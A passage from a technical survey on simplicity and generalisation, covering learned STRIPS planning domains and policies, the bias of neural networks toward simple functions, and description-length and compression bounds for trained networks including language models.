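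When the data contain only move(y), SYNTH+ uses the fact that the agent is in one cell at a time. It tests candidate predicates that can be true of only one object at a time. If such a predicate becomes true of cell y, it must become false of the cell it was true of before, even though the action doesn't name that cell. Once the agent's location is known, SYNTH+ can fill in the missing cell for pick(p) and drop().

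SYNTH+ has to learn some facts before it can learn others. In Blocksworld, it first learns which block the agent is holding. It can then identify the block left out of the action stack(y), which puts the held block on y, and learn which blocks are on which. Gösgens and colleagues prove that SYNTH+ succeeds, given suitable data, if these dependencies are not circular and it is always possible to return to the starting state.

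### Whether the language or the size does the work

Geffner's claim about size does not fit SIFT, which keeps every candidate that passes the test. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* mentions removing redundant predicates only as a possible extension. The original sliding puzzle has two changeable predicates, but SIFT learns 26. One of the extra predicates is true of a cell when the blank is immediately to its right.

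SIFT also gives each action its own static predicate, which lists the combinations of objects that the action allows. The paper notes that shorter static predicates would be more convenient, but that this "has nothing to do with generalization". With enough data, SIFT learns all the changeable predicates that appear in any domain equivalent to the original. It therefore returns one of the longest correct models, which passes every test on larger problems.

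SIFT's success must then come from the language and the objects named in the data, which together leave few possibilities. For Delivery, SIFT had only 62 candidates to test. The Occam bound also relies on there being few possibilities, but it does not cover the larger problems that SIFT solved.

Size may matter more when the data are less informative, as with graphs that name no objects. Experiments on the 4-by-3 grid with four types of move come close to a direct test of this. Bonet and Geffner accepted any domain within their size limits and found 229 that reproduced the graph. Of these, 141 failed on other grids, 78 passed, and the tests on ten did not finish. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the simplest domain for the same graph, and all ten runs with four objects produced one that passed.

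This supports Geffner, but Rodriguez and colleagues also used tighter limits on static predicates and some extra constraints, which may also have affected the result. The advantage disappears when all moves on the grid have the same label. In the earlier experiment with that version, all 28 domains that completed the tests passed without any ranking. In the later experiment, nine of the ten simplest domains passed.

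In Sokoban, SIFT kept 126 predicates on average when it learned from plain sequences, compared with three when it learned from graphs. A preference for fewer predicates might have removed some of the false ones, but the experiments did not test this.

### Short rules for choosing actions

Action schemas predict what an action will do. To choose actions, an agent needs a policy. A general policy solves every problem in a domain. Geffner writes a policy as rules about a few features of the state. In Delivery, where all packages go to one target cell, four features are enough: whether the agent is holding a package, the distance p to the nearest package, the distance t to the target, and the number n of undelivered packages.

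| Situation | Change to bring about |
|---|---|
| Holding nothing, p above 0 | Reduce p |
| Holding nothing, p = 0 | Hold a package |
| Holding a package, t above 0 | Reduce t |
| Holding a package, t = 0, n above 0 | Hold nothing and reduce n |

The agent may take any action that produces the required change. The rules don't refer to any particular cell, package or direction, so they work on grids of any size with any number of packages.

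Geffner wrote this policy by hand, but programs can learn similar ones. In a method that Francès, Bonet and Geffner published in 2021, a grammar combines the domain's predicates into a large pool of features. Each feature has a cost, the number of grammar rules needed to build it. The program then has to choose features and mark some steps in small training problems as good, subject to four conditions:

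- every state from which the goal is reachable has a good step;
- no good step leads to a state from which the goal is unreachable;
- good steps never lead round in a circle;
- for any good step and any other step, at least one chosen feature changes differently in the two.

The last condition ensures that the chosen features contain enough information to recognise a good step. Many sets of features usually meet all four conditions, so the program uses a weighted Max-SAT solver to find the one with the lowest total weight. The policy's rules then follow from how the chosen features change in the good steps.

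Geffner and Bonet report that this method learned a Delivery policy from two small problems in 51 minutes. It chose four features from a pool of 1,373 and produced six rules. A newer method, in which a planner supplies examples of good steps, took a little over two minutes with a pool ten times larger. Its policy had four features and five rules, and solved all 397 test problems. The newer method repeatedly adds the feature that satisfies the most remaining requirements per unit of complexity, rather than searching for the least complex set, and it considers only features that cannot make the policy loop.

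For full Blocksworld, the newer method needed over three and a half hours and produced 24 rules. It failed on some other standard domains, including Rovers, Hiking and Depot. Both methods prefer simple features, so their results cannot show how much that preference contributes to success.

### Scale, noise and the limits of the language

The methods that require the least information handle only small problems. For Blocksworld with a robot arm, the graph for three blocks was too small to yield a general domain. The graph for four blocks has only 125 states, but Rodriguez and colleagues' solver found no domain for it in two hours. SIFT can process graphs with hundreds of thousands of states, but only when each action is labeled with its objects.

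One wrongly recorded action can also make SIFT reject a correct predicate. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* suggests rejecting a predicate only after several sequences contradict it, but leaves this for later work.

STRIPS leaves out continuous and random change, and the learners still fail on some simple worlds that its extension STRIPS+ can express. Bonet and Geffner give the example of an agent made of two green cells, one above the other, that moves as a unit in four directions. The data show which cells are green and how the cells are arranged.

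In STRIPS+, the preconditions for a move to the right can state that z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are both green and that z<sub>1</sub> is above z<sub>2</sub>, which is true of only one pair of cells. But SYNTH has to identify one object at a time, and two cells are green. To pick out the upper one, it would have to refer to the lower one, which it has not yet identified. DIAS, a neural network that learns action schemas, cannot represent this agent's movements either.

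An extra predicate for "the upper green cell" would solve the problem, but the learner would have to invent it, and it would not work for an agent of a different shape.

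## Why neural networks may favour simple functions

A large neural network rules out almost no models before learning begins, unlike a planning language such as STRIPS, which rules out most. The network's weights, its adjustable numbers, determine which function it computes, and with enough of them it can reproduce any labelling of its training examples. Limited capacity therefore cannot explain why trained networks usually predict new cases well.

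### Networks that can fit anything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the problem in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They trained the same network architecture once on the true labels and once on random labels.

| Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
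|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The network had about 1.65 million weights. Random labels slowed training only slightly. When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on new images fell steadily as the random share grew. The networks still learned the pattern in the true labels while memorising the rest.

Random labels for CIFAR10's 50,000 training images contain about 166,000 bits, or 3.3 bits for each choice among ten classes. The network can store all of them, so a generalisation bound based on every function it could express gives no useful guarantee for the true labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, concludes that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak, and that informative bounds must also use something like the size of the weights, compression or the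 bias of the training algorithm.

Weight decay explains little of the accuracy of the network in the table. This technique shrinks all the weights a little at every training step, which has the same effect as penalising the sum of their squares. The network reached 85.75% accuracy without it and 86.03% with it. A simpler network with slightly more weights and no weight decay also fitted the true labels perfectly, but scored only 52% on new images. Networks that fit the training data perfectly and have similar numbers of weights can therefore have very different biases.

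### The share of weight settings that compute each function

Many different weight settings compute the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) proposes that far more settings compute simple functions than complex ones. If so, even picking at random among the settings that fit the training data would usually produce a simple function.

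They tested this on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 binary outputs, and there are 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>) possible functions. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times, without training the network, and counted how often each function appeared.

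The functions' probabilities closely followed Zipf's law. The function of rank r appeared in about 1/(89r) of the draws, so the most common one accounted for about 1% of them. If every function were equally likely, almost none would have appeared twice. If the law holds for all functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although we can directly observe only the first ten of those orders with ten billion draws.

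To measure complexity, they wrote out a function's 128 answers in a fixed order and calculated the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear from left to right. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the function's shortest Boolean expression, so the result does not depend on a single measure.

The theory behind the experiment is a bound similar to the coding theorem for random programs:

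P(f) ≤ 2<sup>−aK(f) + b</sup>

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound limits how common complex functions can be, but it does not prove that simple ones are common. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that perceptrons with random weights are biased towards functions that give the same answer to most inputs. A perceptron is a single unit that adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is positive. The functions it is biased towards have short Boolean expressions because the expression only has to list the exceptions.

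P(f) also defines a description length, −log<sub>2</sub> P(f) bits. By this measure the most common seven-input function takes about 6.5 bits, compared with 128 for writing out its answers. The architecture and the distribution of random weights fix this code before training, as the Occam bound requires. For a learner that draws at random from the weight settings that fit all m training examples, the corresponding bound on the average error ε is

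−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1)

where P(U) is the share of random settings that fit, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose that one random network in a billion fits 1,000 yes/no examples. With 99% confidence, the average error is then at most about 3%. If all labellings were equally likely, only one network in 2<sup>1,000</sup> would fit, and the limit would be about 51%.

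### Weakening the bias

These results show that random networks favour simple functions, but this bias might have little to do with how well trained networks generalise. Testing whether the two are related requires changing the bias, which earlier experiments typically could not do. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias in networks whose units apply the S-shaped function tanh by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution.

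They used the seven-input problem again, with networks of ten layers. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose uniformly among them did no better than chance.

Networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 predicted simple target functions well, and the function they found most often was typically simpler than the target. Networks with a standard deviation of 8 typically found functions more complex than the target and made significantly more errors on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

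The second kind of network was still strongly biased toward simplicity, with its simplest functions about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function. This bias was too weak to help much because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2<sup>K</sup>. If P(f) falls as 2<sup>−K</sup>, the two effects cancel, and random weights produce every level of complexity about equally often. If P(f) falls only as 2<sup>−K/2</sup>, functions of complexity 100 are together about a million times as likely as functions of complexity 60.

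Mingard and colleagues also imposed a restriction bias by discarding every function above a chosen complexity. Errors were lowest when this limit equalled the complexity of the target. Raising the limit further hardly affected the network with the stronger bias, but the errors of the learner that chose functions uniformly grew in proportion to the limit. This supports Wilson's view that a strong enough preference makes restriction unnecessary.

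Wider initial weights also change where training starts, so the comparison alone does not isolate the bias. Mingard and colleagues therefore made a prediction without training any networks. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that random weights produce a function at that level by the chance that the best functions at that level fit a random training set. The results closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks found.

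On photographs and handwritten digits, more widely spread initial weights again led to more errors and more complex functions. For handwritten digits, the gap between the two kinds of network narrowed when a quarter or half of the training labels were random. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so these results are weaker evidence.

### Why simple functions get more of the weight settings

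*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) explains the bias by counting weights that don't affect the function a network computes. Its simplest example is a language in which every description has C bits, but the reader ignores everything after the first END marker. If a function can be described in L bits, including the marker, the remaining C − L bits can take any value. A C-bit string chosen uniformly at random therefore describes that function with probability at least 2<sup>−L</sup>.

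The same thing happens in a neural network. Suppose a network with 100 inputs and ten hidden units computes the correct function, and the learner trains one with 1,000 hidden units. Each weight can take 16 values, including zero. To make the large network compute the same function:

1. Copy the small network into ten of the hidden units. This fixes their 1,000 incoming weights and ten outgoing weights.
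2. Set the outgoing weights of the other 990 units to zero.
3. Give those units any incoming weights at all, since nothing they compute reaches the output.

Only 2,000 of the network's 101,000 weights matter. Each weight has four bits, so a random setting of the weights computes the correct function with probability at least 2<sup>−8,000</sup>. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that if a learner picks at random from the settings that fit its training examples, about 111,000 examples are enough for an error below 5% with 99% confidence. A bound that counted all the weights would require about 5.6 million.

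Their theorem assumes that a small enough network can compute the correct function. ResNet50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million weights, has a 25% error rate on the ImageNet photographs. They estimate that their bound would match that rate if a network with about 159,000 weights could label the photographs correctly, but they cannot check whether such a network exists.

The bias also depends on redundancy, meaning that several descriptions can produce the same function. If each function had only one description in the fixed-length language, choosing uniformly among descriptions would make every function equally likely. All weight settings in these examples are equally probable, so looking for the most probable setting gives no reason to choose a simple function.

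### Small weights and short programs

A preference for small weights could also favour simple functions. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proved that for one class of networks, the smallest possible weight norm is closely related to the length of the shortest program.

The theorem concerns looped transformers. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes a sequence of positions and can move information between them. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, adding a position to its memory each time, until it signals that it has finished. It can therefore run any program. Musat also assumes constant precision, meaning every weight is a multiple of a fixed step and lies within fixed limits.

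In the simplest case the weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. The sum of their squares is then just the number of non-zero weights, N. The theorem states that for a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the smallest N that can compute f satisfies

N ~ K(f)/log<sub>2</sub> K(f)

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. For other step sizes, the same formula gives the smallest norm after a fixed rescaling. The logarithm appears because most of the information is in the positions of the non-zero weights.

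One half of the proof turns a network into a program.

1. Remove every unit that has no non-zero incoming weight. About N units remain at most, so no weight matrix needs more than about N rows or columns.
2. Record how many non-zero weights each row contains, which takes a number of bits proportional to N.
3. For each non-zero weight, record its column in log<sub>2</sub> N bits and then its value.
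4. Add a fixed program that can simulate any looped transformer from such a list.

The result has about N log<sub>2</sub> N bits, plus some multiple of N. The shortest program for f cannot be longer than this, so N must be at least about K(f)/log<sub>2</sub> K(f).

The other half turns a program into a network.

1. Take the shortest program for f, which has K bits, and a square grid of weights with about K/(log<sub>2</sub> K)<sup>2</sup> rows.
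2. Choose a pattern of non-zero weights in the grid to represent the program. About K/log<sub>2</sub> K of them are enough, because they can form at least 2<sup>K</sup> patterns.
3. Add a small circuit that reads one entry of the grid per loop, using one pointer for the row and another for the column.
4. Add a fixed circuit that decodes the pattern and runs the program on the input.

As K grows, the extra circuits become negligible compared with the grid, but the approximation improves very slowly. For a program of a million bits, K/log<sub>2</sub> K is about 50,000, while the formula in Musat's proof gives about 375,000 non-zero weights in the grid. A more efficient grid would need fewer.

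The first half of the proof also gives an error bound that does not depend on the network's total size. A looped transformer with N non-zero weights can be described in about N log<sub>2</sub> N bits, so the Occam bound applies to any such network that fits the data and always halts. If we ignore the smaller terms, a network with 1,000 non-zero weights that fits a million examples has an error of at most about 1%. For a network with a million non-zero weights, the bound is uninformative unless there are more than about 20 million examples.

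Weight decay then becomes a preference for short programs. Describing a non-zero weight takes about log<sub>2</sub> K bits, so if each one adds a penalty of that size, the total penalty roughly equals the length of the program. Musat proves that with a suitable penalty, the best possible result of training with weight decay compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code that uses programs. The ratio of the two total lengths approaches 1 as tasks become more complex.

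This result applies to the global optimum, the best possible weight setting, and does not show whether training gets near it. No algorithm can find the optimum in every case, because that would amount to computing a close approximation to Kolmogorov complexity. Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped networks that can run any program, and points out that language models gain this ability when they write intermediate text and read it back. A network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers lacks this ability.

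Musat also asked whether random weights in looped transformers would reproduce Solomonoff's prior over programs. The answer so far is a partial no. Suppose we draw every weight independently from the same distribution as the network grows. If the expected number of non-zero weights increases without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. If it approaches a finite value, almost no network ever outputs anything. Musat leaves open the possibility that networks with many non-zero weights still favour short programs, because most of those weights might have no effect.

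### Networks without loops

For networks that cannot loop, other measures of complexity replace program length. The measures can differ greatly for the same function, such as one that checks whether an odd number of its ten inputs are 1.

| Way of describing the function | Length |
|---|---|
| Program | A few lines, for any number of inputs |
| Circuit of AND, OR and NOT operations | At most 36 operations |
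| Formula listing every combination that gives "yes" | 512 combinations of ten conditions |

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins groups of conditions with "or", as in "(A and not B) or (C and D)". Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, proves that a simple kind of network with discrete weights corresponds exactly to such formulas. The length of the shortest DNF formula for a function determines the smallest weight norm with which the network can compute that function.

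In these networks, random weights are exponentially more likely to compute functions with short formulas, and weight decay strengthens this preference. Mingard reports that this significantly improves generalisation, but that functions that need long formulas cannot be learned. The parity function, which tests whether an input contains an odd number of ones, needs a long formula even though a very short program can compute it.

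Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, considers ResNets, networks in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Jacot defines the complexity R of a set of weights as roughly the sum of their sizes, with each weight counting more if changing it has a larger effect on the output. If R is small, one can delete most connections without changing the output much. About R²/e² connections are enough to keep the error to at most e, and one can turn these into a circuit of about the same size. Conversely, Jacot shows how to build a ResNet with limited R from a series of increasingly accurate circuits.

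The two directions do not quite match, because minimising R guarantees only a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 operations would be enough, the guarantee allows up to a million. R also differs from the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay penalises. Jacot hopes to prove that gradient descent can find approximately minimal circuits, but has not done so. Such a proof would be remarkable, since no known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit does much better than trying every possibility.

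What counts as simple therefore depends on the architecture, much as the length of a description depends on the language.

### Whether gradient descent adds to the bias

Experiments with random weights leave out training. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that this method picks almost uniformly from the weight settings that fit the data.

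The assumption holds up well as a first approximation. Buzaglo and colleagues describe experiments by Chiang and colleagues (2023), who drew networks at random until one fitted the training data. These networks generalised as well as trained ones, although the method is feasible only with a few dozen examples. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2021 study that compared trained networks with estimates for random sampling on many data sets and architectures, and found that training and random sampling produce particular functions with similar probabilities. In the seven-input experiments, gradient descent also failed to overcome the bias towards complex functions caused by widely spread initial weights, which suggests that any simplicity bias of its own was fairly weak there.

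Buzaglo and colleagues add that if a small network can compute the correct function, then among the weight settings that fit the training data, the share that generalise badly shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. A training method could then generalise badly only if it strongly favoured those rare settings. They leave open when practical methods do this.

In linear models, gradient descent clearly adds a bias. If all weights start at zero, every update adds multiples of the training examples to them, so the weights are always a linear combination of the examples. Among all perfect fits, gradient descent therefore reaches the one with the smallest norm. Musat cites related results for some deeper networks. These results matter because Zhang and colleagues' networks generalised without explicit weight decay. But Musat also cites biases of gradient descent that weight norms do not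 describe.

Mingard finds that training approximates random sampling in wide networks, but that this approximation breaks down when the networks begin to learn features, meaning that their inner layers adapt to the data. Mingard and colleagues suspect that feature learning explains much of deep networks' advantage over other methods on large data sets. They also think that biases from the training method account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4. Their results therefore do more to explain why large networks generalise at all than why the best ones generalise so well.

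### A notion of size for deep learning

Geffner's remark that deep learning has no notion similar to representation size is now too strong. Weight norm and −log<sub>2</sub> P(f) both assign sizes to functions, and proofs for some networks relate these sizes to the lengths of programs, circuits or formulas. In the seven-input experiments, weakening the networks' preference for simple functions made their predictions worse, which is the kind of evidence needed to support Geffner's claim about brevity.

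Size still affects the result less directly here than in a search for the smallest STRIPS domain. Ordinary training never calculates P(f), and weight decay penalises a norm but isn't guaranteed to minimise it. The most direct measurements also come from functions with only 128 possible inputs. A similar preference is plausible in the largest current networks, but the experiments and theorems don't establish how strong it is.

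Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection that the link from simplicity to prediction is a substantive assumption applies to both weight norm and P(f).

Both measures also apply to whole functions. A network could compute a simple function with one tangled set of weights or with separate parts that would work in other situations, and P(f) would be the same in both cases.

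## Measuring the description length of trained networks

The probability that random weights compute a given function defines a description length, but researchers cannot estimate it by sampling random networks for a function that recognises photographs. For a large trained network, they usually look for a code that reproduces the network and count its bits. This count is an upper bound, because a shorter code may exist.

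### Why the number of weights is a poor measure

The simplest way to encode a trained network is to list its weights. A million weights at the usual 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times the 166,000 bits needed to send CIFAR10's 50,000 training labels directly. If the network's shortest description were this long, the network would be a very poor way to describe the labels.

Suppose an engineer gives a network a billion random weights and trains it on ten photographs. Anyone with the training program, the random seed and the photographs can reproduce all billion weights. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Requential Coding* to explain what weight-based compression misses. Such compression can delete weights, round them or look for repetition among them. Random starting weights contain little repetition, so the compressed file stays large even though training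 has added almost no information.

### Prequential coding

Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") avoids describing the weights. The sender and the receiver both have the inputs, the untrained network and the training program with its random seed, but only the sender has the labels.

1. The untrained network gives a probability to each possible first label. The sender encodes the actual label, which takes −log<sub>2</sub> p bits if its probability was p.
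2. Both sides train on the first example and end up with identical networks.
3. The sender encodes the second label with the updated network, and so on.

At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the same final network. The message is short if the network predicts labels accurately before it has trained on them. In practice, the sender and receiver retrain after each block of examples, because retraining after every example would take too long.

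Suppose a table holds eight cubes, which stay put, and eight spheres, which roll off. A learner encodes a label for each block that records whether it stayed put, and keeps a tally for each shape. If k of the first n blocks of a shape stayed put, the learner gives the next one a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of staying put. The first cube's label takes 1 bit, the second 0.58 bits and the eighth 0.17. The labels for the eight cubes take log<sub>2</sub> 9 ≈ 3.2 bits together, and so do those for the spheres, so the whole message takes 6.3 bits, compared with 16 for sending the labels directly. If the blocks come in two colours, each with four cubes and four spheres, a learner that keeps its tallies by colour instead of shape needs 18.6 bits, which is more than sending the labels directly.

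If the learner had started with the final shape tallies, it would have needed only 2.4 bits to encode the 16 labels. The remaining 3.9 bits are an estimate of how much information the learner took from the labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area between the learning curve and the final loss.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used prequential coding to show that deep networks compress their training labels. They compared several ways of sending the CIFAR10 labels, each time counting the bits needed to describe the network.

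| How the sender transmits the labels | Thousands of bits |
|---|---|
| Directly | 166 |
| Network with 32 bits per weight | over 428,000 |
| Network compressed for storage | over 14,000 |
| Network with each weight only as precise as necessary | 89 |
| Prequential code | 45 |

The prequential code needed 0.9 bits per label instead of 3.3, and its final network classified 93% of new images correctly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the message shrank from 199,000 bits to 4,100.

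No code can compress random labels, because almost no list of them has a short description. Description length therefore distinguishes true labels from random ones, which training accuracy did not do for Zhang and colleagues' network.

The prequential code can overstate description length, because a large network may predict badly when it has seen few examples. After 1,000 images, one of Blier and Ollivier's networks encoded each new label in fewer bits than direct transmission, but its total code became shorter only after 5,000 images. Starting with a simpler model and switching to a larger one later reduces the extra length.

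### From a prequential code to the length of the network

The full message describes both the labels and the network. Subtracting the final loss, as in the example with the blocks, estimates the description length of the network alone, but no receiver could rebuild the network from that many bits. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, on average, this estimate is at least the length of the trained weights in a code that gives short descriptions to weights that training often produces from the same inputs.

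The proof requires the trained network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as an ideal observer who knew only the inputs and the final weights would. This condition fails when the network fits the labels badly, or when it has memorised so much that its weights almost determine them.

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR10 and compared the estimated description length with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on new and training examples. The correlation was 0.92, against at most 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. On CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, three of 99 networks fitted so badly that the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a description length.

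The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The prequential total is the sum of the network's losses on labels it has not yet trained on, and the estimate subtracts the final loss on training labels from that total. The estimate is therefore much like a generalisation gap averaged over training, so we would expect it to track the final gap.

Yang and colleagues also derive an error bound, but it gives no useful guarantee. For deterministic training, their code has to record which examples were in the training set. If there are S ways to split the examples into training and test sets, the bound excludes only outcomes with a probability below 1/(2S). If a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong, the probability that a random split would put exactly the correctly classified examples in the training set is 1/S. The bound therefore allows a test error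 of 100%, however short the description.

### Compressing a network to guarantee its accuracy

PAC-Bayes compression bounds apply the reasoning of the Occam bound to compressed networks. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) obtained much tighter guarantees than earlier work by compressing the network during training.

1. Use a seed to fix random starting weights and d random directions in the space of all weights. Train only the d numbers that determine how far to move in each direction.
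2. Round each of these numbers to one of a few values, and train the values as well.
3. Encode the rounded numbers with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common values. Add the list of values, their frequencies and choices such as d.
4. Put the total length and the compressed network's training error into the bound.

If 1,000 numbers (d = 1,000) take four values equally often, they need 2,000 bits, and the list of values and frequencies adds about 100. The starting weights and directions add almost nothing, because the receiver can generate them from the seed. The best network for MNIST took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits.

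The table shows limits on error that each hold with 95% confidence. In the last column, the starting weights came from a network trained on another data set.

| Data set | Error from guessing | Limit from random start | Limit from trained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR100 | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
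| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | not tested |

These limits are far above the errors of good networks, but they show that a network can be short enough for its fit to the training data to be evidence of accuracy on new data. Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether altering the data changed the description length. When they shuffled the labels, every limit rose to 100%, because describing a network that fitted them took more bits than listing the labels. When they shuffled the pixels, convolutional networks lost their advantage over networks without convolution. The training method had little effect on the limits. On CIFAR10, the limit for one architecture was 74.7% with stochastic gradient descent and 75.3% when every step used all the training images.

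Testing a network on examples held back from training is enough if the only goal is a guarantee. According to *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), such a test gives the same guarantee for an add-on of 1,000 bits as for one of a million bits if their errors are equal. Lotfi and colleagues found that some impressive compression bounds are little more than tests of this kind. When they first trained a network on part of the data and then described only the later changes, the error bound for CIFAR10 fell to 16.6%. But nearly all the learning had happened in the first stage, which the description left out, so the bound could not explain that learning.

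Compression bounds are useful mainly as evidence about why a network generalises, but *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, raises two objections to this use. First, ordinary networks often have almost no training error, while their compressed versions can have a lot, so a tight bound may reflect a good compression method rather than the reason the original network generalises. Second, the measured complexity hardly changed with the number of training examples. Lotfi and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds favour networks with fewer weights, although larger networks tend to generalise better.

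### Language models

The successive words of a text are not independent examples, so the standard bounds do not apply to them. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the compression argument to language models by counting each document as one example. As *Bound to Disagree* (2026) explains, the method combined training along random directions with LoRA, a technique that restricts changes to the weights. Because language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, the bounds required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged their predictions.

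Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, counted tokens instead, the words or pieces of words that a model predicts one at a time. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models, with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. Their bound depends on C, the model's length per training token, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With a vocabulary of V tokens, the loss on new tokens exceeds the training loss by at most about

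C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by rounding the weights

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In their example, each weight takes three bits and there are 50,000 possible tokens. C is then about 1/9 and the gap is at most 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats and guessing costs about 11, so the guarantee is informative but loose.

The bound also applies only to next tokens drawn afresh after text from the training data, so it does not cover generalisation to new documents.

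Rounding each weight to a fixed number of bits makes the description length proportional to the number of weights. Prequential coding instead uses bits to encode every unpredictable detail of the training text, including those that leave no useful trace in the model. Qiu and colleagues' *requential coding* avoids both problems by compressing a "student" network that trains on text it generates itself.

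1. The sender and the receiver have identical copies of the student and use a shared seed to generate the same numbered list of random passages.
2. The sender also has a "teacher", a network that trains on real text. A selection rule picks a passage from the list so that, overall, the chosen passages follow the teacher's probabilities.
3. The sender transmits the number of the chosen passage, and both copies of the student train on it.

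The number of bits needed depends on how much the predictions of the student and teacher networks differ. Suppose the student gives each of two symbols a probability of 50%, and the teacher gives them 60% and 40%. Sending a particular symbol with the student's probabilities takes 1 bit. Sending a random sample from the teacher takes only about 0.03 bits per symbol when the sender transmits many at once, and the receiver doesn't need the teacher or the real text.

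For networks with 100 million weights, this code needed 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. Larger networks also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, so Lotfi and colleagues' bounds probably favored small networks because of the code they used. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained models on 2 billion characters of web text. As the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character, compared with 4.56 for guessing. With about 20 training characters per weight, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.26 nats for the largest model. Their bounds for models with up to a billion weights are the best so far, and are tighter than those from a hypothetical method that rounds weights to four bits without losing accuracy.

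The code also distinguishes learnable patterns from randomness. Given equal amounts of data, networks trained on random or endlessly repeating strings had very short codes, those trained on images had longer codes, and those trained on text had the longest. Prequential coding gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text.

But the requential code describes the student, which is only an approximation of the teacher. Its length also includes information that the student later forgets. Qiu and colleagues calculated the lengths without sending the messages, because finding the right passages could take impossibly long. The calculation is enough for a bound, which requires only that the code exists.

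### The local learning coefficient

Another approach measures how precisely one has to specify the weights. At a minimum of the loss, the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the loss by at most ε shrinks roughly as ε<sup>λ</sup> as ε approaches zero, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Each time ε halves, locating an acceptable setting takes about λ more bits.

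With two weights, the coefficient depends on the shape of the loss around the minimum:

| Increase in loss | Acceptable settings | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w<sub>1</sub>² + w<sub>2</sub>² | a disc with area proportional to ε | 1 |
| w<sub>1</sub>² | a strip with width proportional to ε<sup>1/2</sup> | 1/2 |
| w<sub>1</sub>⁴ | a strip with width proportional to ε<sup>1/4</sup> | 1/4 |

If all d weights matter in the ordinary way, as in the first row, λ is d/2. Neural networks have many redundant weights, which make λ smaller. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved that, under technical assumptions, some two-part code for n examples needs only about λ log n more bits than a code based on the true distribution. When λ is d/2, this is ½ log n per parameter, as in the score for Bayesian networks.

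They then tested whether λ tracks compressibility in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a larger estimated λ needed more values to stay within that limit. The relation was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98), although they left some checkpoints out of the fits.

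Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues estimate it by making random changes near the trained weights and measuring how the loss responds, and the result is sensitive to the settings of that procedure. A rise in loss of 0.5 is also large, because λ is defined by what happens as the tolerated rise approaches zero. The close fit suggests the estimates capture something real, but it is a fit between two measures of length and does not test generalisation.

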